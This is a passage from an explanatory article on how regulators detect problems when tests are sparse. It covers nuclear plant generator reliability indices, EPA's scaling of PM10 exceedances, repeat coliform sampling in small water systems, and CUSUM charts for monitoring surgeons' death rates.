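The cap and the failure limit both correct for the prior, under which the first failure adds as much to P as the fourth. The NRC also explored a *mixture prior*, which assumes that equipment is either normal or degraded. Under this prior, one failure is probably bad luck, but several make the degraded state much more likely.

An example with the same 72 starts shows the difference. Suppose that 98% of generators are normal and fail on 0.4% of starts, while 2% are degraded and fail on 5%. The average failure rate is 0.49%, almost the same as the industry baseline.

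| Failures in 72 starts | Failures divided by tests | P with the prior in use | P with the mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

With the mixture prior, one failure barely changes the estimate, but three raise it more than they do with the simpler prior in use. The NRC's exploratory work with the mixture gave good results both for systems that were too sensitive and for systems that were not sensitive enough. The agency kept the simpler prior because the mixture was harder to explain and needed values that nobody had yet worked out, such as the share of equipment that is degraded.

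### Current practice and remaining weaknesses

The NRC still uses the index. Under the version of its rules that took effect in January 2025, it calculates the index over 12 rolling quarters for five systems, the original four plus cooling water. A system is rated white if its index exceeds one in a million per year or if a component exceeds its failure limit.

The method has drawbacks that the old indicator did not. The NRC acknowledged that the method takes owners much more work to set up and is harder for outsiders to follow. The weights also depend on each plant's risk model, so an error in the model can hide a real decline. Because the index adds the effects of separate changes, it underestimates the risk when several items that back each other up deteriorate together.

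The index does not count some failures. NRC inspectors instead assess cases where several components fail at once and faults that normal tests cannot reveal. NEI's draft excludes these hidden faults because nobody has tested for them regularly, so there is no meaningful number of tests to divide the failures by.

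## Particulate air pollution: counting exceedances when most days are not sampled

The nuclear unavailability indicator counted unchecked time against plants, so a failure counted for more when tests were rare. American air quality rules treat days without a sample in a similar way. The rules cover PM10, airborne particles up to about 10 micrometers across, small enough to reach the airways of the chest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards* allows the 24-hour average to rise above 150 micrograms per cubic meter on no more than one day a year, on average. A day above that level, called an *exceedance*, corresponds to a failed test. Agencies round each daily value to the nearest 10, so the lowest value that counts as an exceedance is 155.

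The counting window is normally three calendar years. Some monitors sample only one day in six, often by drawing air through a filter that staff weigh before and after. On average, such a monitor misses five out of every six exceedances.

### Scaling up the count

The first American standard for airborne particles, set in 1971, allowed one observed exceedance a year, so whether a site passed depended partly on how often it took samples. A site with three exceedances every year would always fail with daily sampling. With sampling every sixth day, it would fail in only 7% of years, because at least two of the three exceedances would have to occur on sampled days.

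In *Revisions to the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the PM10 standard and replaced the observed number of exceedances with the expected number, meaning the long-run average if emissions do not change. EPA argued that the new form would be less sensitive to sampling frequency and would give pollution control programs a more stable target.

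Appendix K to Part 50 of the federal regulations explains how to estimate the expected number. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. For each calendar quarter,

e = v × N/n

where v is the number of observed exceedances, N the number of days in the quarter and n the number of days with a result. The agency adds the four quarterly estimates, rounds the sum to one decimal place, averages the latest three years and rounds again. A site fails at 1.1 or more.

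Suppose a monitor samples 15 of the 92 days in a quarter and records one exceedance. The estimate for the quarter is 92/15, or 6.1 exceedances. Even if the monitor records no other exceedance in three years, the average is 6.1/3, or 2.0 per year, and the site fails.

The formula assumes that exceedances are as common on unsampled days as on sampled ones. EPA first proposed applying it to the whole year, but chose quarters to allow for seasonal differences and changes in sampling frequency. Suppose a monitor samples 15 of the 90 days from January to March and then every day for the rest of the year. An exceedance in the first quarter counts as 6.0. With annual scaling, it would count as only 365/290, or 1.3, because daily sampling later in the year would raise the sampling rate for the year as a whole.

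### False alarms and missed violations

The scaled count is correct on average. If a site has one exceedance a year, the monitor misses it five times out of six and counts it as about six the rest of the time. But a single three-year record can only give a result of 0, about 2, about 4 and so on, never the 1 that the standard allows.

A site with exactly one exceedance a year complies with the standard. If exceedances fall at random, each has a 5/6 chance of falling on an unsampled day. The chance that the monitor misses all three in three years is (5/6)³, or 58%, so the site has a 42% chance of failing. A site with three exceedances a year violates the standard, but the monitor has a 19% chance, (5/6)⁹, of missing all nine, in which case the site passes.

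The table gives the same two errors for other schedules, assuming no samples are missed. The failure threshold depends on the schedule because of the scaling.

| Sampling | Observed exceedances needed to fail | Site with one a year fails | Site with three a year passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Every second day | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Every third day | 2 | 26% | 14% |
| Every sixth day | 1 | 42% | 19% |

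More sampling does not always reduce false alarms, because the threshold has to be a whole number. When a site is sampled every second day, two observed exceedances count as four. A site with three real exceedances has a 50% chance of at least two falling on sampled days.

The figures for daily sampling are zero only because the example fixes the number of exceedances, which in reality varies with the weather. If exceedances follow the Poisson formula with a long-run average of one a year, a site has a 35% chance of failing with daily sampling and 39% with sampling every sixth day. For a site that averages three a year, the chance of passing is 2% with daily sampling and 22% with sampling every sixth day. Daily sampling therefore only slightly reduces the chance of failing a site exactly at the limit, but greatly reduces the chance of passing a site well above it.

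Exceedances may also occur on consecutive days, for example during several days of still air. If a site's three exceedances are consecutive, the monitor has a 50% chance of sampling one of them, instead of 42%.

Several industry groups and state and local agencies told EPA that the new form could wrongly classify areas as violating the standard. Some preferred to allow five or more exceedances a year, which would give more events to count. With a limit of five a year and one-in-six-day sampling, a site exactly at the limit would still fail 47% of the time, but a site at three times the limit would pass only 1.4% of the time, compared with 19% under a limit of one. At the same concentration threshold, however, the rule would allow more days of heavy pollution. Environmental groups opposed it, and EPA kept the limit of one. For finer particles, EPA later adopted a standard based on the 98th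 percentile of daily values, which allows about seven days a year above the threshold.

### Counting the first exceedance once

EPA acknowledged that a single observed exceedance could make a complying site fail, especially if the site did not sample every day. Its solution was to leave the first observed exceedance unscaled under certain conditions. In the eCFR, these are:

- the quarter had only one observed exceedance;
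- daily sampling starts afterwards and continues for four calendar quarters;
- the monitor produces results on at least 75% of the days in that period.

If a monitor already samples every day, its first exceedance also counts as one, provided that it has results for 75% of the quarter.

In Example 1 of Appendix K, a monitor has results for 39 of the 92 days in a quarter and records one exceedance, which counts as 92/39, or 2.36. The estimates for the other three quarters are 2.30, 0 and 0, so the year's total is 4.66, rounded to 4.7. With no exceedances in the two previous years, the three-year average is 1.6 and the site fails.

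In Example 2, the first exceedance counts as 1.0 because the site starts daily sampling after it. The estimate for the next three quarters combined is 1.2, which brings the year's total to 2.2. The three-year average is 0.7, so the site passes. The numbers in both examples are consistent with two observed exceedances, one before the end of the first quarter and one later. The site in Example 2 passes because its estimate depends much less on unsampled days than the estimate in Example 1.

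Counting the first exceedance without scaling assumes that it was the only one in its quarter. EPA considered this reasonable because it allowed incomplete sampling only in areas that did not initially need a state pollution control plan and in areas with estimated maximum concentrations below 80% of the standard. Sites in these areas are unlikely to violate the standard. Suppose that, among sites sampled every sixth day, nine in ten have a single exceedance in three years and one in ten has nine. With scaling alone, 17% of the first group and 81% of the second would fail. Because the first group is much larger, about two-thirds of the failing sites would be meeting the standard.

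EPA also argued that a site that really violates the standard should record more exceedances during the year of daily sampling. How likely this is depends on how serious the violation is. With complete daily sampling and no other observed exceedances in the window, the site fails only if it has at least three more in those four quarters. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of this is 8% for a site that averages one exceedance a year, 58% for one that averages three and 94% for one that averages six. The provision therefore removes most false alarms, but a site with three times the permitted number still has a 42% chance of passing after its first observed exceedance.

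The provision is a form of escalation, like the repeat samples that water suppliers take after a positive result. Four quarters of daily sampling take 365 samples instead of about 61. If the site doesn't start daily sampling as required, the agency scales up every observed exceedance, including the first.

A longer window can also keep a site from failing because of one observation. Under Appendix K, an agency may use more than three years of data if it includes every additional year that is representative and sufficiently complete. One exceedance scaled to 6.1 averages 1.2 per year over five years, which fails, but 1.0 over six, which passes. As with the diesel generators, the older results may no longer represent current conditions. When emissions have changed, the agency may use only the most recent representative years or adjust for the trend, with the approval of EPA's regional administrator.

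### How much data a site needs

A monitor must normally deliver at least 75% of its scheduled samples in every quarter. EPA's original proposal would have accepted 12 samples per quarter from any site, including those required to sample every day. Commenters objected that 12 samples could not show that such a site complied, and EPA agreed.

A site with three exceedances a year has about a 28% chance of recording none in three years if it takes 12 samples per quarter. If it has to sample daily and delivers 75% of the results, it passes only if the monitor records two or fewer of the nine exceedances, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

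One or two missed samples can also turn a pass into a failure. A monitor that samples every third day should produce 30 or 31 results in a 92-day quarter. With 30 results, one exceedance counts as 3.1 and gives a three-year average of 1.0, so the site passes. With 29 results, it counts as 3.2 and the average rounds to 1.1, so the site fails.

Less complete data may be enough to prove a violation. Four observed exceedances in one year give a three-year average of at least 1.3, whatever happened on the missing days. Similarly, if a monitor that takes hourly readings has too few for a valid daily average, the agency replaces the missing hours with zeros and still counts the day as an exceedance if the average is above the standard.

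### Samples taken because pollution was suspected

Staff sometimes take extra samples when they expect high pollution. Those days are more likely than other days to exceed the standard, so the simple formula would overestimate exceedances on unsampled days.

Appendix K corrects for this by dividing the quarter into periods, each running from one scheduled sample to the day before the next. It calls these periods *strata*. For each one, the agency divides the number of observed exceedances by the number of samples. It then averages these fractions over all the strata that have a sample and multiplies by the number of days in the quarter:

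e = (N/m) · Σ(vⱼ/kⱼ)

Here m is the number of strata with samples, and vⱼ and kⱼ are the numbers of exceedances and samples in stratum j. If every stratum has one sample, this formula gives the same result as the simple one.

In Example 3, a monitor has 15 scheduled samples in a quarter of 92 days. Staff suspect high pollution in one six-day period and take five extra samples, so they have a result for every day of that period. They miss one scheduled sample elsewhere, which leaves 19 samples in 14 strata. The six-day period has two exceedances and the rest of the quarter has none. The estimate is (92/14) × (2/6), or 2.19. The simple formula would give 2 × 92/19, or 9.68. If the site had no other exceedances in three years, it would pass with the estimate of 2.19 but fail with 9.68.

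Without the extra samples, the scheduled sample would have had two chances in six of falling on a day with an exceedance, which would have counted as 92/14, or 6.57. Otherwise the count would have been zero. The average of these outcomes is 2.19, so the extra samples keep the count from depending on which day the schedule picked.

As a side effect, the correction could let a site avoid failing without a full year of daily sampling. Suppose a monitor has samples in all 15 strata and records one exceedance. If staff have also sampled the other five days of that stratum and found no more, the exceedance counts as (92/15) × (1/6), or 1.0, instead of 6.1. But staff using filters would have to suspect the exceedance before they had the result. A used filter has to rest in controlled conditions for at least 24 hours before they weigh it, and by then they would have missed a day or more.

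### The 2024 amendments

EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) kept the 24-hour PM10 standard. The scaling formulas, the treatment of the first exceedance and all three examples in Appendix K are unchanged from the 2022 edition. Amendments since that edition added the rule on days with missing hours and changed which results belong to a site's record.

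Agencies now calculate the estimate for each site instead of each monitor. They designate a primary monitor at each site, and if it has no result for a day, they use a result from another monitor there. With regional approval, they may also combine data from two nearby sites, for example when a monitor has moved, if the measured concentrations do not differ substantially.

This can make a large difference at a site with a filter sampler that runs every sixth day and a second approved monitor that runs daily. If only the filter sampler's results are used, one exceedance in a quarter counts as about six. Adding the daily monitor's results completes the record, so that exceedance counts as one, but any exceedances on days when the filter sampler does not run also count.

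## Bacteria in small water systems: repeat samples after a first positive

Some air monitors switch to daily sampling after a first exceedance. American drinking water rules also require more tests after a first positive result, but much sooner. The operator must take three more samples within 24 hours of learning of the result.

The samples are tested for coliforms, a group of mostly harmless bacteria common in soil, on plants and in feces. Coliforms in tap water suggest that contamination can get into the pipes. *E. coli*, a coliform that almost always comes from a human or animal gut, is a more serious sign. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013), known as the Revised Total Coliform Rule, applies to all of the roughly 155,000 public water systems in the US. If a system takes fewer than 40 samples a month, two positive samples in a month trigger an *assessment*, a search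 for the cause.

Many small systems take fewer than two samples a month. Groundwater systems that supply up to 1,000 people in places such as campgrounds and restaurants normally take one sample a quarter, and the state may allow one a year. Systems of the same size that supply homes normally take one a month, and the state may allow one a quarter. If the trigger is two positive samples in one month, none of these systems could reach it through routine samples alone.

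Even a rarely tested system could reach a threshold of one positive sample, but EPA rejected that threshold in its original 1989 rule, *Drinking Water; National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Total Coliforms*. The agency argued that coliforms are so widespread that an occasional positive sample does not necessarily mean a health risk.

### How a second positive becomes possible

Under eCFR's *Repeat monitoring and E. coli requirements*, the operator must take at least three repeat samples for each positive one, normally all on the same day. Unless the system's sampling plan names other places, one must come from the same tap, one from within five service connections upstream and one from within five downstream. Repeat samples count toward the threshold, so a single positive repeat triggers the assessment.

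Failing to take all the repeats also triggers an assessment. One commenter feared that operators might skip the repeats and do a superficial assessment to avoid finding *E. coli*. EPA replied that an assessment costs about four times as much as three repeat samples, so skipping the repeats saves money only if the operator thinks the chance of a positive repeat is above 75%. An operator who fears *E. coli* has another reason to skip them, because finding it means a violation and a public notice. The rule limits this motive by making it a violation to miss repeats when the first sample contained *E. coli*.

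Systems that sample quarterly or yearly must also take three extra routine samples in the following month. eCFR's *Routine monitoring requirements for non-community water systems serving 1,000 or fewer people* lets the state waive them after a site visit, or if it has found the cause and the system has fixed the problem or soon will. The state cannot waive them solely because the repeat samples were negative.

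### Moving to monthly sampling and back

The operator can carry out the basic assessment, called Level 1. A Level 2 assessment is more thorough and requires a state-approved assessor. A system needs one after an *E. coli* violation, or after a second Level 1 trigger within 12 months unless the state has established that the system found and fixed the first problem. Systems that sample yearly also need one after triggers in two consecutive years, because their samples can be slightly more than 12 months apart and a 12-month window might miss the second trigger.

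A campground or similar system that samples quarterly or yearly must change to monthly sampling after any of these events:

- a Level 2 trigger, or two Level 1 triggers within 12 months;
- an *E. coli* violation;
- failure to carry out a required assessment or repair;
- for quarterly samplers, two monitoring violations, such as missed samples, within 12 months, or one violation and one Level 1 assessment.

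A system that samples yearly moves to quarterly sampling if it misses its sample. EPA had proposed monthly sampling but relaxed the requirement after commenters pointed out that small businesses often have staff shortages and no certified operator.

To return to quarterly sampling, a system needs 12 months without a trigger or violation, a protected water source, an inspection within the last year, and no remaining *sanitary defects* (faults that could let contamination in). To return to yearly sampling, it also needs a yearly state visit and at least one further safeguard, such as continuous disinfection or a certified operator. An approved Level 2 assessment can replace the visit.

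Commenters called these conditions too strict, but a year without a trigger is weak evidence by itself that a system is free of contamination. If a system is contaminated four times a year for 14 days each, and half the samples taken during those periods are positive, it still has about a 41% chance of completing a year of monthly sampling without a trigger. The inspection and the extra safeguard therefore matter more than the year without a trigger.

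### What changed in 2013

The revision reduced the number of follow-up samples for small systems but made their results more consequential. Systems had to comply from April 2016.

| | 1989 rule | 2013 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Two positives in a month | Violation and public notice | Assessment and repair of any defects |
| Repeat samples, systems serving up to 1,000 people | 4 | 3 |
| Routine samples in the next month, quarterly and yearly samplers | 5 | 3 |
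| Repeat samples not taken | Monitoring violation | Assessment |

In a webinar on the revision, EPA (2013) also noted that the old rule had no criteria for staying on reduced sampling. A system that had once qualified could stay on it without showing that it still qualified.

Some commenters objected to dropping the violation, because the threat of having to notify customers had encouraged good maintenance. EPA answered that many coliforms have no direct bearing on health, and that the old rule had not required anyone to look for the cause. One commenter objected that fewer samples would find less contamination. EPA agreed that this could happen, but its model predicted that the assessments and repairs would prevent more *E. coli* violations than the old rule did. That prediction depends on how often an assessment finds the real defect.

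### The chance of catching a two-week contamination

Follow-up samples begin only after a routine sample has been positive. Suppose a system's water is contaminated for 14 days, and each sample taken in that time has a 50% chance of being positive. A quarterly sample falls within the episode with probability 14/91, or 15%, and is positive with probability 7.7%. If the three repeats are independent, the chance that at least one is positive is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance of reaching the trigger is therefore

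(14/91) × 0.5 × 0.875 = 6.7%

The table compares this with yearly and monthly sampling. The last column assumes one such episode every year.

| Routine sampling | Sample falls in the episode | First positive | Trigger reached | Average wait for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 60 years |
| Quarterly | 15% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 15 years |
| Monthly | 46% | 23% | 20% | 5 years |

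More follow-up samples can't raise the chance of a trigger above the chance of a first positive. With quarterly sampling, a fourth repeat would raise the chance of a trigger from 6.7% to 7.2%, and a hundred repeats would raise it only to 7.7%. The three extra samples in the following month could add at most one percentage point, and usually less, because a two-week episode has often ended by then. Routine sampling every month instead of every quarter triples the chance of a trigger.

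The extra samples help more with weak contamination that persists. If every sample taken during the year has a 10% chance of being positive, a quarterly sample and its repeats reach the trigger 2.7% of the time. Adding the extra samples and their own repeats raises this to 3.4%.

The move to monthly sampling rarely comes in time to catch brief contamination. Suppose a system that samples quarterly is contaminated for 14 days in every quarter, or 15% of the time. Unless a sample contains *E. coli*, the chance of two triggers in a given year is about 2.5%.

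Repeat samples reduce false alarms with little loss of power. Suppose 1% of samples from clean water are positive because of careless handling. With quarterly sampling and a threshold of one, a false alarm occurs every 25 years on average. If the alarm also requires a positive among three independent repeats, the average wait is about 840 years, while power falls by an eighth. Repeats help less when the tap is dirty, because it can also contaminate the repeat taken there. The assessment includes checking the sampling site for such problems.

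### When repeats agree, or come too late

Samples from neighboring taps on the same day are unlikely to be independent. Correlation among the repeats makes a trigger less likely. If all three always gave the same result, they would give no more information than one sample, and the chance of a trigger with quarterly sampling would fall from 6.7% to 3.8%. Correlation between the repeats and the first sample makes a trigger more likely. If the repeats also always agreed with the first sample, every first positive would lead to a trigger, and the chance would rise to 7.7%.

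The repeats may also come after the contamination has ended, since the laboratory needs time to test the first sample and the operator then has up to 24 hours. If an episode lasts d days, the repeats come g days after the first sample and each sample is positive with probability q, then

chance of a trigger = (d − g)/T × q × [1 − (1 − q)³]

provided that d is longer than g and no longer than the test interval T. With a two-day delay, the chance for a 14-day episode and quarterly sampling falls from 6.7% to 5.8%. With a delay of a week, which would need the state's permission, it falls to 3.4%. Short episodes suffer most. For a three-day episode, a two-day delay lowers the chance from 1.4% to 0.5%, and an episode of two days or less can't trigger an assessment unless the operator fails to take the repeats.

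In such cases, three negative repeats can follow a genuine positive. EPA said in the 1989 rule that two negative samples at or near the same tap do not prove that the first positive was wrong, because coliforms are unevenly spread through the pipes. It had proposed five repeats for every system. Many commenters thought two were enough, and EPA settled on four for the smallest systems and three for the rest.

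### What EPA's sampling records show

EPA analyzed past sampling records to support its proposal in the Federal Register (2010) to reduce the number of repeat samples from four to three. The agency divided water systems into 27 groups by type, size, water source and disinfection, and estimated how often routine and repeat samples were positive in each group, using a model in which the positive rate varies from system to system.

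Repeat samples were positive four to ten times as often as routine samples. In the smallest undisinfected groundwater systems serving passing visitors, an average of 4.8% of routine samples were positive, compared with 28% of repeat samples. EPA took this as evidence that contamination often persists long enough to show up in repeat samples.

Differences between systems could explain part of the increase. Systems with frequent contamination produce most of the first positives, so they also take most of the repeats. In the group just described, the median system had a routine positive rate of only 1.3%, far below the average. If rates across systems follow a beta distribution, the type EPA used, with this mean and median, a second sample would be positive about 18% of the time after a first positive, even if contamination never lasted from one sample to the next. The remaining increase, from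 18% to 28%, is better evidence of persistence.

The records also show that repeats are not independent. Small undisinfected groundwater systems had 2,953 sets with at least one positive repeat, and 77% of these had more than one. If the four repeats were independent and each had a 28% chance of being positive, the share would be 43%. This helps explain why EPA could drop the fourth repeat. The three remaining samples would include a positive in every set that had several and in about three-quarters of the sets that had only one, so about 94% of the triggers would remain.

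These figures measure how well repeat samples confirm a positive sample, but not how many contaminations passed unnoticed between routine samples, because nobody sampled the water then. A typical system would rarely get a first warning. At the median rate of 1.3%, a system sampled quarterly would have a positive routine sample once every 19 years on average, and one sampled yearly would have one every 77 years.

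### Why EPA allows rare sampling

EPA acknowledges that systems sampling less than monthly, especially those sampling yearly, are less likely to detect contamination. It allows reduced sampling because sampling is a significant cost for a small system and because states can then concentrate on systems with known problems. Only groundwater systems serving up to 1,000 people can qualify. Surface water systems are excluded because surface water tends to carry much more contamination and the systems that treat it are usually more complex.

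The advisory committee that drafted the main recommendations relied on an annual visit to help find problems in systems that sample once a year. According to the Federal Register, it believed a yearly sample with a visit would reveal at least as many problems as quarterly samples without one.

This is plausible because a sample detects contamination, which may last only days, while a visit can find the defect that let it in. A cracked well casing, for example, remains until somebody repairs it. Suppose a defect causes one 14-day episode a year. Quarterly samples then trigger an assessment in 6.7% of years and a yearly sample in 1.7%. The visit makes up the difference if it finds the defect one time in 20. If the defect causes four episodes a year, the visit has to find it about one time in five. Inspectors can probably do that for a damaged well cap, but not for a crack in a buried pipe.

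Well-timed samples can also compensate for infrequent sampling. Campgrounds and other seasonal systems must normally sample in every month they operate, because contamination can enter while the pipes are empty and heavy use in season strains the system. If the state allows fewer samples, the operator must take them in a designated period, such as the time of highest demand or greatest vulnerability. Suppose a 14-day contamination always occurs in the same three summer months. A yearly sample taken at random within those months has a 15% chance of falling during the contamination, the same as with quarterly sampling, while a yearly sample taken in spring, before the campground fills up, would miss it.

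## Surgeons with few operations: running scores instead of yearly counts

A water supplier can take extra samples after a positive one, but a surgeon can't operate on extra patients to find out whether a death was bad luck. Each operation counts as a test here, and the test fails if the patient dies within a set time, usually 30 or 90 days.

In June 2013, England's National Health Service published outcomes for individual surgeons in ten specialties. *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, by Walker, Neuburger and colleagues, examined whether surgeons did enough operations for such figures to reveal poor performance, defined as double the national death rate. Typical caseloads were about 100 a year in heart surgery and ten in bowel cancer surgery, according to *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), a summary from their university, the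 London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The median bowel cancer surgeon would have needed to do ten times as many operations for even a 60% chance of detecting a doubled death rate.

Three years of data were enough for about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons, but for only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of those who remove part of the stomach or esophagus. With five years of data, the last two figures rose to about a third, but the researchers warned that a surgeon's skill and methods may change over so long a period (Healio, 2013).

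*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with the caseloads surgeons had actually reported. The median colon cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. They calculated that the published figures would identify only about 20% of surgeons with three times that death rate.

This is partly because their limit was stricter than they intended. A power of 20% matches an alarm at seven deaths in 55 operations, which an average surgeon would reach only 0.1% of the time, while the stated aim was 2.5%. An alarm at five deaths would be close to that aim, at 2.4%, and would catch 56% of surgeons whose death rate had tripled. It would still catch only 23% of those whose rate had doubled, so the main conclusion holds.

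### Seven deaths in 16 operations

de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*, examined the record of de Leval himself, a heart surgeon in London. Between 1987 and 1993 he performed 104 arterial switch operations on newborns whose two main arteries were connected to the wrong sides of the heart. Only one of the first 52 patients died. Then he lost patients 53, 55, 59, 63, 64, 67 and 68. He visited another hospital after the 55th and 64th operations, and retrained at a third after the 68th. One of the remaining 36 patients died.

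If the true death rate was 5%, the chance of seven deaths in 16 operations is about six in a million. But de Leval and colleagues picked these 16 because of the deaths. The series of 104 operations contains 89 stretches of 16 consecutive operations, so the chance of such a cluster somewhere in it is at most 89 times as high, or about 0.05%, which still makes bad luck a poor explanation.

Their chart plotted total deaths against two sloping lines, designed to distinguish a death rate of 2% from one of 5%. After n operations, the "alert" line was at 1.46 + 0.033n deaths and the "alarm" line was at 3.11 + 0.033n. The total crossed the alert line at patient 59 and the alarm line at patient 64. At de Leval's average pace of 18 operations a year, the alarm would have come about eight months after the cluster began.

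A second chart also counted near misses, in which the team had to put the baby back on the heart-lung machine. It gave an alert at patient 49, before the cluster of deaths had begun, and an alarm at patient 59. More frequent events provide evidence sooner if they have the same causes as the deaths. The causes did not match perfectly here, since near misses continued after the retraining even though deaths became rare again.

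An alarm also doesn't identify what the surgeon should change. After his visits, de Leval used a drug called phenoxybenzamine less often. The later analysis suggested that the drug had been protecting his patients, although the evidence was weak.

### Calculating the score

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper on factory inspection by the British statistician E. S. Page. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, describe the version now common in surgery. It requires two death rates, one acceptable and one poor. Suppose these are 2% and 4%. The score starts at zero, and staff update it after every operation:

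1. Divide the probability of the outcome at the poor rate by its probability at the acceptable rate, and take the natural logarithm. A death gives ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693, and a survival gives ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.
2. Add the result to the score.
3. If the score is now below zero, set it to zero.
4. If the score has reached a chosen limit, raise the alarm, investigate, and restart from zero.

The score after operation t is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where wₜ is the logarithm from the first step. One death takes 34 survivals to cancel. With a limit of 3, the alarm goes off only after at least five deaths fairly close together.

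This rule detects the chosen poor rate soonest, on average, of all rules with the same average number of operations between false alarms. Steiner and colleagues take this result from a 1986 proof by the statistician George Moustakides.

The third step, the floor at zero, stops old successes from canceling new failures. De Leval's chart had no floor. With logarithms for rates of 2% and 5%, a death adds 0.916 and a survival subtracts 0.031, so his score after the first 52 operations was −0.67. Most of the increase from the first death of the cluster only brought the score back to zero. With a floor and the same limits, the alert would have come by patient 55 instead of 59, and the alarm by patient 63 instead of 64. The floor also makes false alarms more frequent, so the limits would have to be somewhat higher.

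### From operations to years

Statisticians describe a running score by its *average run length*, the average number of tests until it raises an alarm. This average should be high when performance is acceptable and low when performance is poor.

At a death rate of 4%, the score in the example rises by an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or 0.0079, per operation. Dividing the limit of 3 by this gives very roughly 380 operations, or more than seven years for a surgeon who does 50 a year. This overestimates the delay because the score cannot fall below its floor. A fuller calculation gives about 290 operations, or still almost six years.

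To choose the limit, the hospital first decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm. Steiner and colleagues divide the range of possible scores into about 250 steps and work out the chance of moving from each step to every other. The average run length for any limit then follows from a set of linear equations. The same kind of calculation gives these figures for the example:

| Limit | Operations to a false alarm (2%) | Operations to a true alarm (4%) | Years to each at 50 a year |
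|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 170 | 20 and 3.5 |
| 3 | 3,400 | 290 | 67 and 6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 410 | 200 and 8 |

Raising the limit by one makes false alarms at least three times as rare but delays a true alarm by only about 120 operations.

The average run length is a number of tests, so multiplying it by the test interval gives a time. Steiner and colleagues set a chart limit of 4.5 for a British heart surgery center, which gave a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average and a true alarm after an average of 215 if the odds of death doubled. The center operated on about 1,000 patients a year, so these figures are equivalent to about nine years and less than three months. For one surgeon with 50 patients a year, the same chart would give a false alarm about every 190 years and take more than four years to detect the doubling.

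Although a running score uses every result, it helps little when tests are rare. The degraded standby unit is tested four times a year and fails one test in 20. A score with a limit of 4 raises the alarm after about ten years, compared with 11.5 years for the rule of two failures in the last 30 tests.

The average time between false alarms can also mislead. At a limit of 3, the surgeon with 50 operations a year has a false alarm every 67 years on average, but still has about a 13% chance of one in the first ten years.

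### Gaps between deaths and sliding counts

A simpler chart records the number of successes between consecutive failures and raises an alarm if that number is too low. An average of 49 patients survive between deaths at a death rate of 2%, and 24 at a rate of 4%.

A single gap between deaths is weak evidence, because short gaps are common at any death rate. If the death rate is p, the chance that the next death comes within g operations is 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ, so for small g, doubling the death rate only about doubles the chance of a short gap. Even the strictest single-gap rule, which raises an alarm when two patients die in a row, gives a false alarm every 2,550 operations on average and takes an average of 650 to detect the doubled rate. The running score with a limit of 3 gives fewer false alarms and detects the doubled rate in less than half as many operations. In de Leval's series, the two-in-a-row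 rule would have raised the alarm at patient 64, the same patient as his own chart, but only because his death rate had risen so steeply.

The chart is more powerful if it counts the operations over several deaths, or if staff add up the gaps. In the example, a gap of g survivals followed by a death changes the running score by 0.693 − 0.0206g, unless the floor stops the score from falling further. A CUSUM therefore combines successive gaps.

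A sliding count adds up the failures in the most recent tests, as the diesel generator rule does. Statisticians call the highest count in any window of a given length a *scan statistic*. It can show whether failures cluster in time even if nobody knows what the failure rate should be. If de Leval's nine deaths had fallen at random among his 104 operations, the chance of seven or more in some stretch of 16 would have been at most 0.15%. Trying many window lengths would raise this figure, but probably not enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

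A well-chosen sliding count can do as well as a running score. Consider a CUSUM with a limit of 1.35, designed to distinguish diesel generators with p = 0.05 from those with p = 0.10. It gives a false alarm every 146 tests and a true alarm after 40, almost the same as the rule of three failures in the last 20 tests.

The window for a sliding count is hard to choose. De Leval and colleagues imagine what a surgeon could have told the parents of patient 65. Four of the last ten patients had died, a rate of 40%, but the rate over all 64 patients was 9.4%, or six deaths. A sliding count also gives a death full weight until it leaves the window and none afterwards. De Leval and colleagues tried a moving average as well, in which each result loses 7% of its weight with every new case. It gave an estimated death rate of 34% at patient 68, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 57%. The running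 score and the moving average both avoid a sharp cutoff, but someone still has to choose what rate counts as poor for the running score and how quickly the moving average discounts old results.

### Patients with different risks

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths, so Steiner and colleagues adjust the score for each patient's predicted risk of death, p. If the chart is meant to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds ln(2/(1 + p)) and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). When a patient with a 2.5% risk dies, the score rises by 0.67. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, a death raises the score by only 0.26, and survival lowers it by 0.43.

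They tested this on 6,994 heart operations from 1992 to 1998, using the first two years to estimate the risks. Before adjusting for risk, the trainee surgeons appeared to be doing unusually well and one experienced surgeon unusually badly. Both signals disappeared after the adjustment. The trainees had been given easier cases, and if an operation went wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record.

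Risk adjustment also lets surgeons influence their own scores. The risk model left out lung disease and the technical difficulty of operating on the coronary arteries, partly because a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths that triggered each alarm, since the chart doesn't show whether the cause was a mistake by the surgeon or poor care on the ward.

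The limit may need to change when the mix of patients changes. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios for a heart surgery data set and found more false alarms when the patients' average risk was lower.

### When a good record hides a bad run

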